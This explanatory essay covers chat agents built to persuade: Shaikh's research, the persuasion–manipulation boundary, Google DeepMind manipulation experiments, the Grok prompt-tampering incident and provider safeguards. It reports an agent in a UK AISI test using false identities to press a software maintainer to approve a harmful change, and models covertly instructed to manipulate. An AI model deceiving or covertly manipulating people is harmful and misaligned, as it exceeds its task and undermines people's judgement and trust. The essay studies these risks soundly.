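# Chat agents built to change people's opinions

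## The idea of a chat agent built to persuade

A persuasive agent is a conversational program built to move a person's opinion towards a set viewpoint. The person it talks with is called the recipient. The operator, whoever deploys the agent, chooses the viewpoint. For example, the agent might argue that a city should build more housing or that a vaccine is safe. The program may run on hand-written rules or on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on enormous quantities of writing.

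Samira Shaikh, a computer scientist, set out the idea in a doctoral dissertation at the University at Albany, *Persuasion in online communication* (2016), and summarized it in *A Persuasive Virtual Chat Agent Based on Sociolinguistic Theories of Influence* (2017). Most chatbots of the time had a fixed job, such as booking flights or keeping someone company, but Shaikh wanted a system that would communicate on purpose, "without any restrictions on domain or genre or task", and persuade people of its own view. In an interview for Digital Trends' *Future chatbots will be able to argue with you*, she gave politics, social issues and the choice of a brand of paper towels as possible subjects. She also asked whether the agent could notice and counteract attempts at persuasion by other people in the conversation.

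### Persuading people and passing for one

Shaikh stated that the agent did not have to seem human enough to pass the Turing test or win the Loebner Prize, two goals that had inspired many earlier chatbots.

The test comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. The Loebner Prize turned the idea into a yearly contest. According to the BBC (2015), judges chatted with a program and a person at the same time and tried to tell them apart. The most human-like program won an award, and one that fooled half the judges would have won $100,000 and ended the contest permanently.

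Language models have since passed the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a three-party version that Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran with nearly 500 people. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it was not. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish judges to catch ChatGPT 5.2, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written standard. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly at the end, 16 got it wrong and three were undecided. Many were misled because they took colloquial language as a sign of a person.

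The results of these experiments depended only on whether interrogators could tell which of two strangers was the human, so a machine can pass without changing anyone's mind about housing or vaccines. An agent can, at least in principle, persuade someone who knows that the arguments come from a program. Passing and persuading may also require different skills. Bergen attributed the models' success to their making mistakes as a person would, and it is far from obvious that mistakes help an argument.

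Shaikh's earlier work was closer to the Turing test. In *VCA*, Shaikh, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2010) gave an agent in a public chat room the more modest social goal of changing the topic. They judged 9 of its 16 contributions appropriate to the conversation. The other participants tolerated its odd remarks at first but later began to ignore it. For the next round of tests, the researchers planned to ask participants whether they had noticed a program among them. By the time of the dissertation, the survey questions were about the topic under discussion, such as whether the legal drinking age should be lowered from 21 to 18.

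She was still interested in Turing's question, "Can machines think?", which she told Digital Trends had drawn her into the field. She said she chose persuasion because people do it nearly everywhere, so a machine would need to do it too before it could be really intelligent. Even someone who doubts that intelligence requires persuasion could find persuasive agents worth studying, because they affect people the same way whether or not they think.

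### Belief, attitude, persuasion and manipulation

A belief is something a person takes to be true about an object or policy, more or less strongly, such as that a lower drinking age would lead to more road accidents. An attitude is the person's overall evaluation of that object or policy, favourable or unfavourable. The everyday word "opinion" covers both. Shaikh borrowed a model from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen in which a change in beliefs leads to a change in attitude and eventually in behaviour. On that model, an agent built to shift someone's attitude to the drinking age should try to change their beliefs about accidents, personal freedom and so on, rather than the attitude directly.

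Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or attitudes through communication that the person remains free to reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Must Read* (2025), a survey of research on persuasion by computer, makes a similar distinction between beneficial uses and "manipulation and unethical influence". The distinction is harder to apply to a transcript than to define. An agent that cites a genuine accident figure is persuading, but one that invents the figure is manipulating, even though the recipient reads much the same sentence and may change their opinion by the same amount. Measuring opinions before and after the conversation therefore can't distinguish the two, so someone has to check what the agent wrote.

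An agent that passes for human deceives people about what it is, even if its arguments are honest. Jones called the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". Shaikh does not say in the 2017 summary whether the people in her experiments knew that one of the others in the chat might be a program.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Suppose recipients rate their support for a lower drinking age from 0 to 100, talk with an agent that argues for it, and then rate their support again. If the average rises from 40 to 52, the twelve-point increase can't simply be treated as the agent's persuasive effect, because people's answers also change for other reasons. Recipients have thought about the question in the meantime, and they may have guessed what the researchers hope to see. Anyone who gave an unusually extreme answer the first time will also tend to give a milder one the second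 time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

To subtract all this, researchers assign some people at random to a control group. A good control is a conversation of the same length with the same program on an unrelated subject, so the groups differ only in whether the agent argued for the viewpoint. If the control group's average goes from 40 to 43, the persuasive effect is the remaining nine points.

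Researchers usually report such a difference in percentage points. They use the same unit for shares of people, such as the proportion who would vote for the change, so the two are easy to confuse. A nine-point gain in a vote means that the "yes" share is nine points larger than it would have been, but a nine-point gain on a rating scale could mean that everyone warmed slightly to the policy and nobody changed sides.

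The other common unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers in the example have a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect is 9 divided by 30, or 0.3 standard deviations. This lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. But the same nine points amount to more standard deviations among people who mostly agreed with one another to begin with.

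### Shaikh's experiment

Shaikh began by collecting people's beliefs about social issues, then used the answers to develop survey questions and build a stock of arguments for and against each position. The agent followed rules for when to use arguments from this stock and did not compose its own sentences. The working system fell well short of the aim because it could argue only about issues for which Shaikh had already gathered arguments, and every new topic required another round of collecting.

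She then put the agent into live group chats with three people, two who held the majority opinion on the topic and one who held the minority opinion. The agent argued for an extreme version of the minority opinion. This setup came from research on minority influence, which had found that minorities can sway a group if they keep their views consistent and negotiate flexibly. In some sessions a hidden human operator, the "wizard", played the agent, and in others the program ran by itself. Participants filled in a survey before and after the discussion.

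Over ten sessions with 30 participants in total, Shaikh found a statistically significant change in overall attitude (Wilcoxon T = 12, p = 0.03). The T and p values do not fit a sample of 30 people in any straightforward way.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the difference between each person's two scores. It discards anyone whose score did not change, ranks the remaining differences by size, and adds up the ranks of the increases and of the decreases separately. T is the smaller sum. If there was no systematic change, each difference is as likely to be an increase as a decrease, and the two sums should be roughly equal. With twelve differences the ranks add up to 78, so T = 12 means the sums were 12 and 66. Of the 4,096 ways to assign pluses and minuses to twelve ranks, 140 give a split at least that uneven in either direction, so p = 140/4,096 = 0.034, which matches the published value.

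T = 12 would give a p-value of around one in eight million with 30 non-zero differences, but 0.13, which is not significant, with ten (one for each session). About a dozen differences would fit, as would eleven if Shaikh ran a one-sided test.

Shaikh does not give the unit of analysis in the summary, so we can only guess where the 12 comes from. Perhaps 18 of the 30 people ended with exactly the attitude they started with, and the test dropped them. That is plausible if the survey asked for an overall attitude on a short scale, but less so if Shaikh calculated each attitude from many belief scores, since exact ties would then be rare. Or the test may have covered only some of the participants. If the first explanation is right, the result is much less impressive than "30 participants" suggests, because most of their attitudes did not change.

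A bigger difficulty is that the summary includes no comparison with groups that held the same discussion without the agent, although Shaikh calls the experiments controlled. People who discuss a political question change their minds anyway. In *Using Arguments to Persuade*, a study of group chats between people about a rent-control initiative, 26% of participants changed their opinion, as measured by their votes, and they were more likely to do so when the other side had used more arguments. Each of Shaikh's groups also contained a human who held the minority opinion and could argue for it. If the majority members moved towards that opinion, the human ally may explain part of the shift. Regression to the mean may also explain part of it, since Shaikh had composed the groups by opinion.

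The summary does not make clear whether the ten sessions used the program, the hidden human (the "wizard") or a mixture. Only sessions in which the program ran alone are evidence about whether a machine can persuade. The three people in a session also heard one another, so their changes were not independent. The test assumes independence, and violating that assumption in this way tends to make the p-value smaller than it should be.

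The experiment shows only that, after discussions that included the agent, the attitudes that changed did so mostly in one direction. Shaikh took this as evidence that the agent was persuasive, and it may well have been. But there is no estimate of how large the effect was, and a sample of this size could hardly have produced a useful one. If she had added a control group of another 30 people and compared final opinions, the study would have had at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is over 20 points on the 100-point scale in the earlier example.

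### The loop inside a persuasive agent

Shaikh's design shows the parts of a persuasive agent unusually clearly, regardless of how strong its results are. An agent might aim to win support for a drinking age of 18, and its goal and viewpoint stay fixed throughout. When a recipient writes that younger drinkers would cause more crashes, the agent uses this to form a picture of the recipient. In Shaikh's program, this picture was an estimate of how strongly the person held each belief and whether they saw it as good or bad. The agent then chooses a move, such as agreeing, disagreeing or asserting something new, and finds a message that makes that move. Shaikh's agent took its messages from a stock of arguments. When the recipient replies, the agent updates its picture of them and chooses again.

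A language model can follow the same loop without a separate component for each step. In the Finnish Turing test, the model received a description of its role and the conversation so far at every turn, and generated the next answer from them. An operator can make a simple persuasive agent by supplying a viewpoint instead of a role. This agent can write about any topic without anyone collecting arguments first, which Shaikh wanted but her own system could not do. However, its picture of the recipient and its choice of move are now internal to the model, whereas Shaikh could look up her program's belief estimates directly.

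In either design, the operator cannot control the recipient's reply. The recipient can raise an objection, go off topic or start arguing for the opposite view. Shaikh wanted her agent to recognise the last of these and keep to its own position.

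## What separates persuasion from ordinary conversation

The same program can tell one person when the polls open and argue with the next about how to vote. What sets the two conversations apart is what each party is trying to get out of them. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues on this basis in their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, set out the six types:

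| Type | Starting situation | Each party's goal | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | Persuade the other | Resolve the conflict by talking |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof, or destroy one | Increase knowledge and agreement |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions |
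| Deliberation | The parties need to act | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
| Negotiation | Interests conflict, but the parties need to cooperate | Get the most for oneself | Make a deal |
| Quarrel | The parties are antagonists | Strike at the other and win in the eyes of onlookers | Reach an accommodation, perhaps a provisional one |

Types of dialogue are models of how a conversation ought to go, and real conversations mix them. Someone who asks what the minimum wage is wants information. Someone who asks whether the government should raise it seems to be deliberating, since the question is about what to do, but neither the person asking nor a chatbot can raise it. Walton makes this point about student debates on banning fraternities or legalising drugs in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*. People can try to persuade each other about an action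 that none of them can take.

In a deliberation, according to Walton, the parties have to share their information and preferences, whereas in a persuasion dialogue each presents only what helps its own case. A recipient who believes a program is helping them make up their mind will therefore expect it to include unfavorable facts, which a persuasive agent may leave out.

Conversations also change type partway through, often harmlessly. In one of Walton's examples, two people deliberating about how to hang a picture realise they need a hammer and a nail, and start negotiating over who will fetch which, which helps them hang the picture. Walton and Macagno also describe shifts in which one party puts its own purpose ahead of the agreed goal, and they treat these as a fallacious strategy. An agent that uses a request for information to argue its viewpoint makes this kind of shift, unless the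 recipient knows and accepts it.

### What a persuasion dialogue asks of the parties

By Walton's definition, one party rationally persuades another of a claim when the other did not accept the claim before but accepts every premise of the argument for it, and the argument is valid by standards both agreed on at the start. The persuader therefore has to argue from what the other person already believes. If someone thinks higher wages would close local shops, an argument that assumes the shops would stay open won't persuade them until the agent has also argued for that assumption.

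*Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, by the computer scientist Henry Prakken, reviews formal systems that reduce persuasion to a few moves, such as making a claim, asking why, giving reasons, conceding and retracting. In his example, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes that it has one but cites newspaper reports of airbags inflating for no reason. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then points to the car's very high top speed, and Paul takes back his claim. The rules of these systems track what each party has publicly committed to, which need not match what they privately believe, so the rules are as easy to apply to a program as to a person.

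Retraction is an essential part of critical discussion. According to Walton, a party must give up a statement it has accepted as soon as the other side proves it false. Krabbe (1999) adds in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* that someone who never retracts anything, even in the face of cogent arguments, is hardly a reasonable discussant. Every successful discussion must also end with a retraction, because either the proponent gives up the thesis or the opponent gives up their doubt.

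A speaker who retracts a reason loses less than one who retracts a thesis. In another of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold because the almanac says so. When Olga questions the almanac, he drops that argument but keeps his thesis, citing the weather reports instead.

Like Peter, a persuasive agent can withdraw a figure that the recipient has refuted and offer a better one. But it can't give up its viewpoint, because the operator chose that in advance, so the discussion can succeed in Krabbe's sense only if the recipient gives way. The agent is therefore more like a barrister than like Paul. Walton counts trials as persuasion dialogues even though the advocates don't concede, but a trial has opposing counsel and a judge or jury. In a private chat, the recipient has to both argue the other side and decide, usually without preparation.

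### Does persuasion require intent?

BJ Fogg, who founded the study of computers as persuasive technology, thought that persuasion requires intent. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas but doesn't persuade them to, because it has no intentions. In Fogg's view, computers have none either, so a computer is persuasive only if it inherits an intent from the people who make it, distribute it or choose to use it.

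Standard definitions of persuasion require intent. In a definition that the survey *Must Read* calls widely adopted, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe describes persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person keeps some freedom. Unlike Fogg, he does not count failed attempts. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, points out that the persuader also wants the other person's attitude to move in a particular direction.

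In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside drop the requirement that persuasion be intentional, defining AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether the company's language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and who became convinced that it was sentient. Google had not intended this, and it is hard to say whether LaMDA "intended" anything.

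Slanted training data might lead an assistant to dwell on job losses whenever people ask about the minimum wage, making its users more sceptical of raising it. Burtell and Woodside would call this persuasion. Fogg would call it persuasion only if somebody wanted the slant or used the assistant because of it. The transcripts would be the same either way, and so would the difference in opinion between users and a control group.

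An assistant that flatters its users is harder to classify. It tells supporters of a higher minimum wage that they are right, and tells opponents the same. Suppose one recipient moves from 60 to 70 on a scale of support and another moves from 40 to 30. The average is still 50, so an experiment that compared only averages would find no persuasive effect. The assistant has persuaded both people by Burtell and Woodside's definition, but by the intent-based definitions it has probably persuaded neither of anything about wages, since nobody was trying to move opinion in either direction. The provider may only have wanted people to keep talking. Burtell and Woodside describe a companion chatbot, Xiaoice, that was explicitly designed to increase the number of conversational turns per session. It averaged 23, compared with nine in text-message conversations between people.

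Defining persuasion by its effect is better for studying what AI does to public opinion, because an accidental slant in a popular assistant could matter more than any campaign. But this definition is too broad for identifying persuasive agents, since taken literally it covers a program that corrects someone's belief about when a museum closes. A persuasive agent needs a goal, as intent-based definitions require. Those definitions are hard to apply, because an operator can deny having had a goal and, as Fogg acknowledged, making inferences about intentions is "tricky business".

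### A test that looks only at behaviour

Outsiders can look for a goal in a program's behavior without a theory of what programs want. They can check whether it changes its approach when the recipient resists but keeps the same aim, and whether it treats a changed opinion as success. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the heating for longer if someone leaves a window open and stops when the room reaches that temperature.

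To apply the test to a chatbot, researchers could play several recipients who open with the same question. One accepts the first answer, one objects that small businesses would suffer, one objects that prices would rise, and one starts out on the other side. The biased assistant favors the same side with all of them, but it has no particular response to resistance and may just repeat itself or drop the subject. The flatterer adapts readily, but its conclusion changes with the recipient. A persuasive agent changes its arguments for each recipient but always argues for the same viewpoint.

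A good tutor, like a persuader, has a fixed goal of changing what someone believes and varies the means of reaching it. For example, a tutor tries one explanation after another until the pupil accepts that dividing by a half doubles a number. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) lists education among the types of dialogue that later researchers added to the original six.

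To tell a persuasive agent from an honest tutor, an assistant meant to inform, or a flatterer, researchers could raise one sound objection and one bad one. The tutor or informing assistant should revise its conclusion after the sound objection and keep it after the bad one. A flatterer gives way to both, and a persuasive agent keeps its viewpoint through both, though it may drop a supporting claim. This won't always work, because people disagree about which objections are sound on political questions, and an operator may have picked a viewpoint that happens to be correct.

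An assistant built to inform has finished once the recipient understands the issue, whichever side they take, whereas a persuasive agent keeps arguing if the recipient understands but still disagrees. Once the recipient agrees, it stops arguing or asks for something further, such as a signature on a petition. How the operator runs the system may also be evidence that it is built to persuade, for instance if the operator records opinions before and after each chat and keeps the version of the agent that changes them most.

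A leaflet written to persuade fails the test because it can't respond to anyone. So the test identifies goal-directed messaging rather than persuasion in general.

### The same question answered twice

Suppose someone asks two programs whether the government should raise the minimum wage. One is an assistant designed to inform, and the other is a persuasive agent whose operator has assigned it the view that the wage should go up.

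In the first turn, the assistant explains that a rise would help workers who keep their jobs and hours, that economists disagree about how many would lose them, and that much depends on its size. The agent also begins with higher pay, but it mentions the disagreement more briefly and asks what worries the recipient most. The answer will show which objection to address, but a helpful assistant might ask the same question, so nobody could tell the two apart with confidence yet.

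The recipient then writes that the café on their street would have to cut its staff's hours. The assistant replies that this can happen, especially where profits are thin, and that lower staff turnover might offset some of the cost. The agent calls this a reasonable concern and makes the same point about turnover, but presents it as the answer to the problem. The two replies contain nearly the same facts, but the agent tries to remove the objection, while the assistant leaves it for the recipient to weigh.

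In the third turn the recipient points out that the café's two employees have both been there for ten years, so there is no turnover to reduce. The objection is sound, and both programs withdraw the claim. The assistant then says that a rise would mostly be a cost for this café, and that this counts against the policy. The agent instead says that the café's customers would have more money to spend. Only the assistant has changed its overall answer. Replacing a withdrawn argument once is weak evidence of persuasion, since Peter did the same with his almanac, but several replacements in a row, all supporting the same conclusion, would be much stronger evidence.

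Finally, the recipient says that a small rise might be all right. The assistant notes that a small rise would also do less for low-paid workers, and doesn't press further. The agent welcomes the concession as progress and asks whether the recipient would support a larger rise phased in over several years.

A useful test would be to run both programs again with a recipient who strongly favours a rise from the start. The assistant should bring up businesses like the café without prompting, but the agent's purpose doesn't require it to.

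### Where manipulation begins

Arguing for a fixed conclusion doesn't make an agent manipulative, since advocates do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. But according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks don't reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation in such systems.

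Philosophers have not settled the boundary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis as people imagine them, but if it includes any non-rational influence, it also covers dressing up for a job interview. A narrower version defines manipulation as hidden influence, but people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are obvious. The second family treats manipulation as trickery that produces a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, which fits guilt trips but not nagging. The third treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which explains nagging but not deception.

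Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, although it is then unclear what the two have in common. Defining manipulation as deceiving people or bypassing their judgement covers the hidden and deceptive cases well, but it covers pressure only when the pressure wears someone down until they stop weighing the reasons. That could matter for chatbots, which can keep raising a subject for as long as a conversation lasts.

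People can also manipulate others with honest statements. McKenna describes a historian who seems to set out the facts neutrally but has chosen only those that flatter a favourite figure. Each fact may be true and a real reason for the conclusion, and readers may change their minds because of those reasons. McKenna says this might even count as rational persuasion, but it is clearly manipulative.

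The same message can fall on either side of the boundary. Suppose the agent writes, truthfully, that a neighbouring city raised its minimum wage and employment there kept growing. If the recipient knows that the agent is arguing for a rise, they can discount the example and ask about other cities. If they have asked for a balanced summary, and the agent knows of two cities where employment fell, the same sentence misleads them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) puts most weight on this difference between open advocacy and the covert pursuit of an objective the user has no reason to suspect. But an agent that announces its viewpoint can still mislead people, for example by inventing a statistic.

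Whether an appeal to emotion is fair also depends on the facts. An agent that tells a waiter they could lose their job because of a policy is giving a fair warning if the risk is substantial, but it is manipulating them if it has exaggerated the risk to frighten them.

Persuasion can do harm even when the recipient ends up with a correct opinion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An agent that uses a made-up figure to convince someone that a safe vaccine is safe may leave them better off, but it has still undermined their ability to judge for themselves.

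The same researchers, at Google DeepMind, tried to measure both kinds of harm in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. Its instructions were to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive or make things up in the other. A control group read one-sided cards instead of having a conversation.

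A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. These figures depend heavily on what counts as manipulation. A count of fear appeals can include fair warnings, and the eight tactics leave out the selective use of true facts. By the standard of *The Hidden Puppet Master*, arguably every conversation in both conditions was manipulative, because the participants did not know the model's goal.

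Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for all such influence, so their measure of its effect combines the effects of honest and manipulative arguments. On public policy, the model changed more opinions than the cards did, both with and without instructions to manipulate, and the two versions did not differ significantly. That doesn't show the tactics were useless, since about 70% of replies contained none of them even when the model had those instructions. In the other two domains, the instructions led more people to strengthen an existing belief about the investments and more people to switch their preference between supplements.

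## How people hand persuasion over to a machine

In the Google DeepMind experiments, researchers set the goal, but the model wrote every reply. Shaikh described persuading people with technology as a way to "delegate a central function of human communication to a computer".

She handed over much less to her program than people now hand over to a language model. Her program only picked a move and a ready-made argument to suit the conversation. An operator who uses a language model also hands over the wording, and with it many small decisions they may never look at.

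### From the operator's goal to the agent's message

Suppose a campaign group wants a city council to vote to allow taller blocks of flats. The group picks a viewpoint that serves this goal, such as that taller buildings would bring rents down. Groups with different goals can pick the same viewpoint. A tenants' union that wants lower rents and a property developer that wants to raise the value of a site might deploy agents that make identical arguments, and a recipient who read only the arguments couldn't tell which agent was whose.

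The group then writes the viewpoint into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the recipient's first message. The instructions can set a different position for each recipient. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. If a participant had no opinion, the researchers picked the chatbot's side at random.

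The provider limits what the operator can get from the model. It trains the model, runs filters alongside it, and sets rules that the operator has to accept. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewards its model Claude during training for replies that reflect chosen values, including equal treatment of opposing political views. Anthropic also adds explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, its own chat site. An operator who builds a separate agent on Claude writes the system prompt, so those instructions are missing. Training for balance evidently doesn't stop a model from arguing one side when its instructions require it, since Velez and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as one of their two models.

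Within those limits, the agent chooses the arguments, the tone and the timing. Velez and colleagues told their chatbots to bring up basic income only when a conversation touched on a topic such as financial stability or the economic effects of AI, and at most once per session. Over eight weeks, participants whose chatbot favoured basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot opposed it. Arguments in favour were easier to fit in naturally. But a second model judged whether each mention sounded natural, and if a closing paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted it before the participant saw it.

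Briefing a human persuader involves some of the same choices as briefing a model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Professional canvassers had seven days' notice of the task but no paid preparation. Elite debaters voted on which policy positions to argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The models received a prompt telling them to persuade by providing information. They needed no research period because they could draw on what they had learned in training, but this left no notes for anyone to inspect beforehand.

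In the study's test of political attitudes, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, about 51 each. At that rate, a campaign would need nearly 2,000 canvassers to hold 100,000 conversations. Some would ask what a line in the script meant, some would report that residents were worried about parking, and a few might refuse to deliver the message, so the campaign would have many chances to learn that it had got something wrong. An agent could hold all 100,000 conversations under one system prompt, and a mistake in that prompt could affect every one of them.

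| | Human canvasser | Shaikh's program | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the viewpoint | The campaign | Shaikh | The operator |
| Who words the arguments | The campaign and the canvasser | People who answered her survey | The model |
| Who picks the moment | The canvasser | The program, following Shaikh's rules | The model, following the operator's instructions |
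| What could stop a bad message | The canvasser's own judgement | Shaikh's choice of arguments | The provider's training and filters, or checks by the operator |

### Who answers for the message

The operator is responsible for the goal, the viewpoint and the decision to use an agent at all. Fogg compared the duties of people who design persuasive technology with those of salespeople, coaches and religious leaders, and thought designers should at least avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. When one company designs the whole product, it is clear who has those duties. But the provider of a language model may not know which viewpoint an operator has assigned, and the operator doesn't know in detail how the provider trained the model. Each can therefore blame the other if the agent tells tenants something false about their leases.

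When a canvasser invents a figure, the canvasser and the campaign share the blame. A chat agent can't pay damages or lose a job, so either people take on its share of the blame or no one does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

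The tribunal could calculate the customer's loss, but someone who comes to support taller buildings because an agent made up a statistic has usually lost nothing that a court could compensate. So even if courts elsewhere follow the same principle, liability will probably restrain persuasive agents less than customer-service ones.

I don't expect any formula to settle every case, but a reasonable starting point for assigning responsibility is what each party could have found out and changed. The operator can read transcripts. The provider can test whether its model makes up evidence when told to win an argument. The recipient also has some responsibility, because persuasion leaves people free to reject what they hear. That responsibility is much smaller if the agent has hidden its purpose from them.

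### Whose viewpoint is it?

Shaikh wanted an agent that could persuade people "to its own view", but in her experiments she had given it that view. Fogg's account of inherited intent helps identify whose intent a technology serves. In his terms, endogenous intent comes from the designer, as with a video game that teaches children healthy habits. Exogenous intent comes from whoever distributes the technology, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become more organised. Autogenous intent comes from the user, such as someone who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating.

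Fogg accepted that these categories overlap, and language models increase the overlap. The campaign group designed the agent that argues for taller buildings, but it only distributes the underlying model, which the provider built for general use. If a smoker asks a chatbot to talk them out of smoking, the operator and the recipient are the same person, so there is much less reason to worry about a hidden purpose.

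According to Fogg, a viewpoint is never the agent's own. That may be right, but it doesn't help explain why a particular agent keeps arguing for a particular thing. It is more practical to ask what would have to change for the agent to stop, which could be the system prompt, the training or the task.

#### A viewpoint assigned by instruction

If an agent's viewpoint comes from its system prompt, the agent is playing a role it was given, and reversing the prompt reverses its argument, as it did for basic income.

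The instruction can also come from inside the provider. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification", made early on 14 May to Grok's prompt on the social network X, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who made the change.

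When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the topic, according to SpaceDaily. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but xAI's statement confirmed that this one existed. The two accounts differ only on whether the company had approved it. The claims also stopped within a few hours, as one would expect if they came from the prompt and not from training.

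xAI stated that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. If so, the company did not choose the viewpoint, but it was still responsible for a process that an employee could get around. It had less excuse because, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out, it had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. xAI then published Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

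Grok may have been more like a leaflet than a persuasive agent, since these reports don't describe it adapting its argument to people who objected. It was also easy to catch, because people notice when a conversation about baseball turns to South Africa. A prompt that made a chatbot favour certain sources whenever politics came up would be much harder to notice from the conversations alone. Publishing the complete prompt helps people spot such an instruction, but it doesn't show them any leaning the model acquired in training.

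#### A leaning acquired in training

A language model first learns from text in which some positions are more common, or better argued, than others. Post-training, which further shapes how the model behaves, then rewards replies that human raters prefer, or that a reward model (a model trained to score replies in the raters' place) scores highly. Either stage can give the model a leaning that nobody intended. Providers can also train for a leaning deliberately, and even training for balance involves choosing which views deserve equal treatment.

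Researchers could check whether a model leans towards a policy by instructing it to argue for the policy with some recipients and against it with others. Suppose it moves opinion nine points towards the policy when arguing for it and five points away when arguing against it. The instruction accounts for about seven points in either direction, and the remaining two points in favour could come from the model's leaning. But they could equally arise because the policy has better arguments on its side, or because its opponents were easier to move than its supporters.

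These explanations are hard to separate, as the basic-income chatbot shows. When it argued against the payment, it often acknowledged the supposed benefits first, but when it argued in favour, it often left out the drawbacks. That might reflect a leaning towards the policy, but it might also be a sensible way to approach someone who likes it. Everyone who received the arguments against the payment either liked the policy or had no opinion.

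Anthropic checks for political bias by comparing its models' responses to prompts from across the political spectrum. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence scores poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. These scores are useful evidence of how the models treat people who already have a view, but weaker evidence of which considerations the models raise first with someone who has none, where a leaning might matter more.

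#### Persuasion as a means to another task

An agent may also try to persuade people even if no one gave it a viewpoint to promote. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent working on a cybersecurity challenge used false identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve a harmful change. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm.

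Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception emerged from the agent's persistent pursuit of the task, though AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In Fogg's terms, the agent had no persuasive intent to inherit, because the evaluators wanted the challenge solved and did not care about the maintainer's opinion. But judging by its behaviour, the agent was plainly trying to get someone to agree to something. If any persuasive goal can be called an agent's own, this one can, even though it only served an end that people had set.

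The people who set an agent's task remain responsible for what it does. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had not reassessed the risks quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions, told ABC News (*AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack*, 2026) that the field needed stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. That is true, but it emphasises the evaluator's responsibility, and the provider trained the model that chose deception. Anyone who now gives a capable agent a difficult task and access to the public has been warned that it may deceive people.

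### How delegation fails

An agent may refuse the task, which the operator will see as a failure but the provider may see as a safeguard working. Anthropic tested its models on 600 single prompts about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. The models were less reliable in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried step by step to set up an influence operation. There, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

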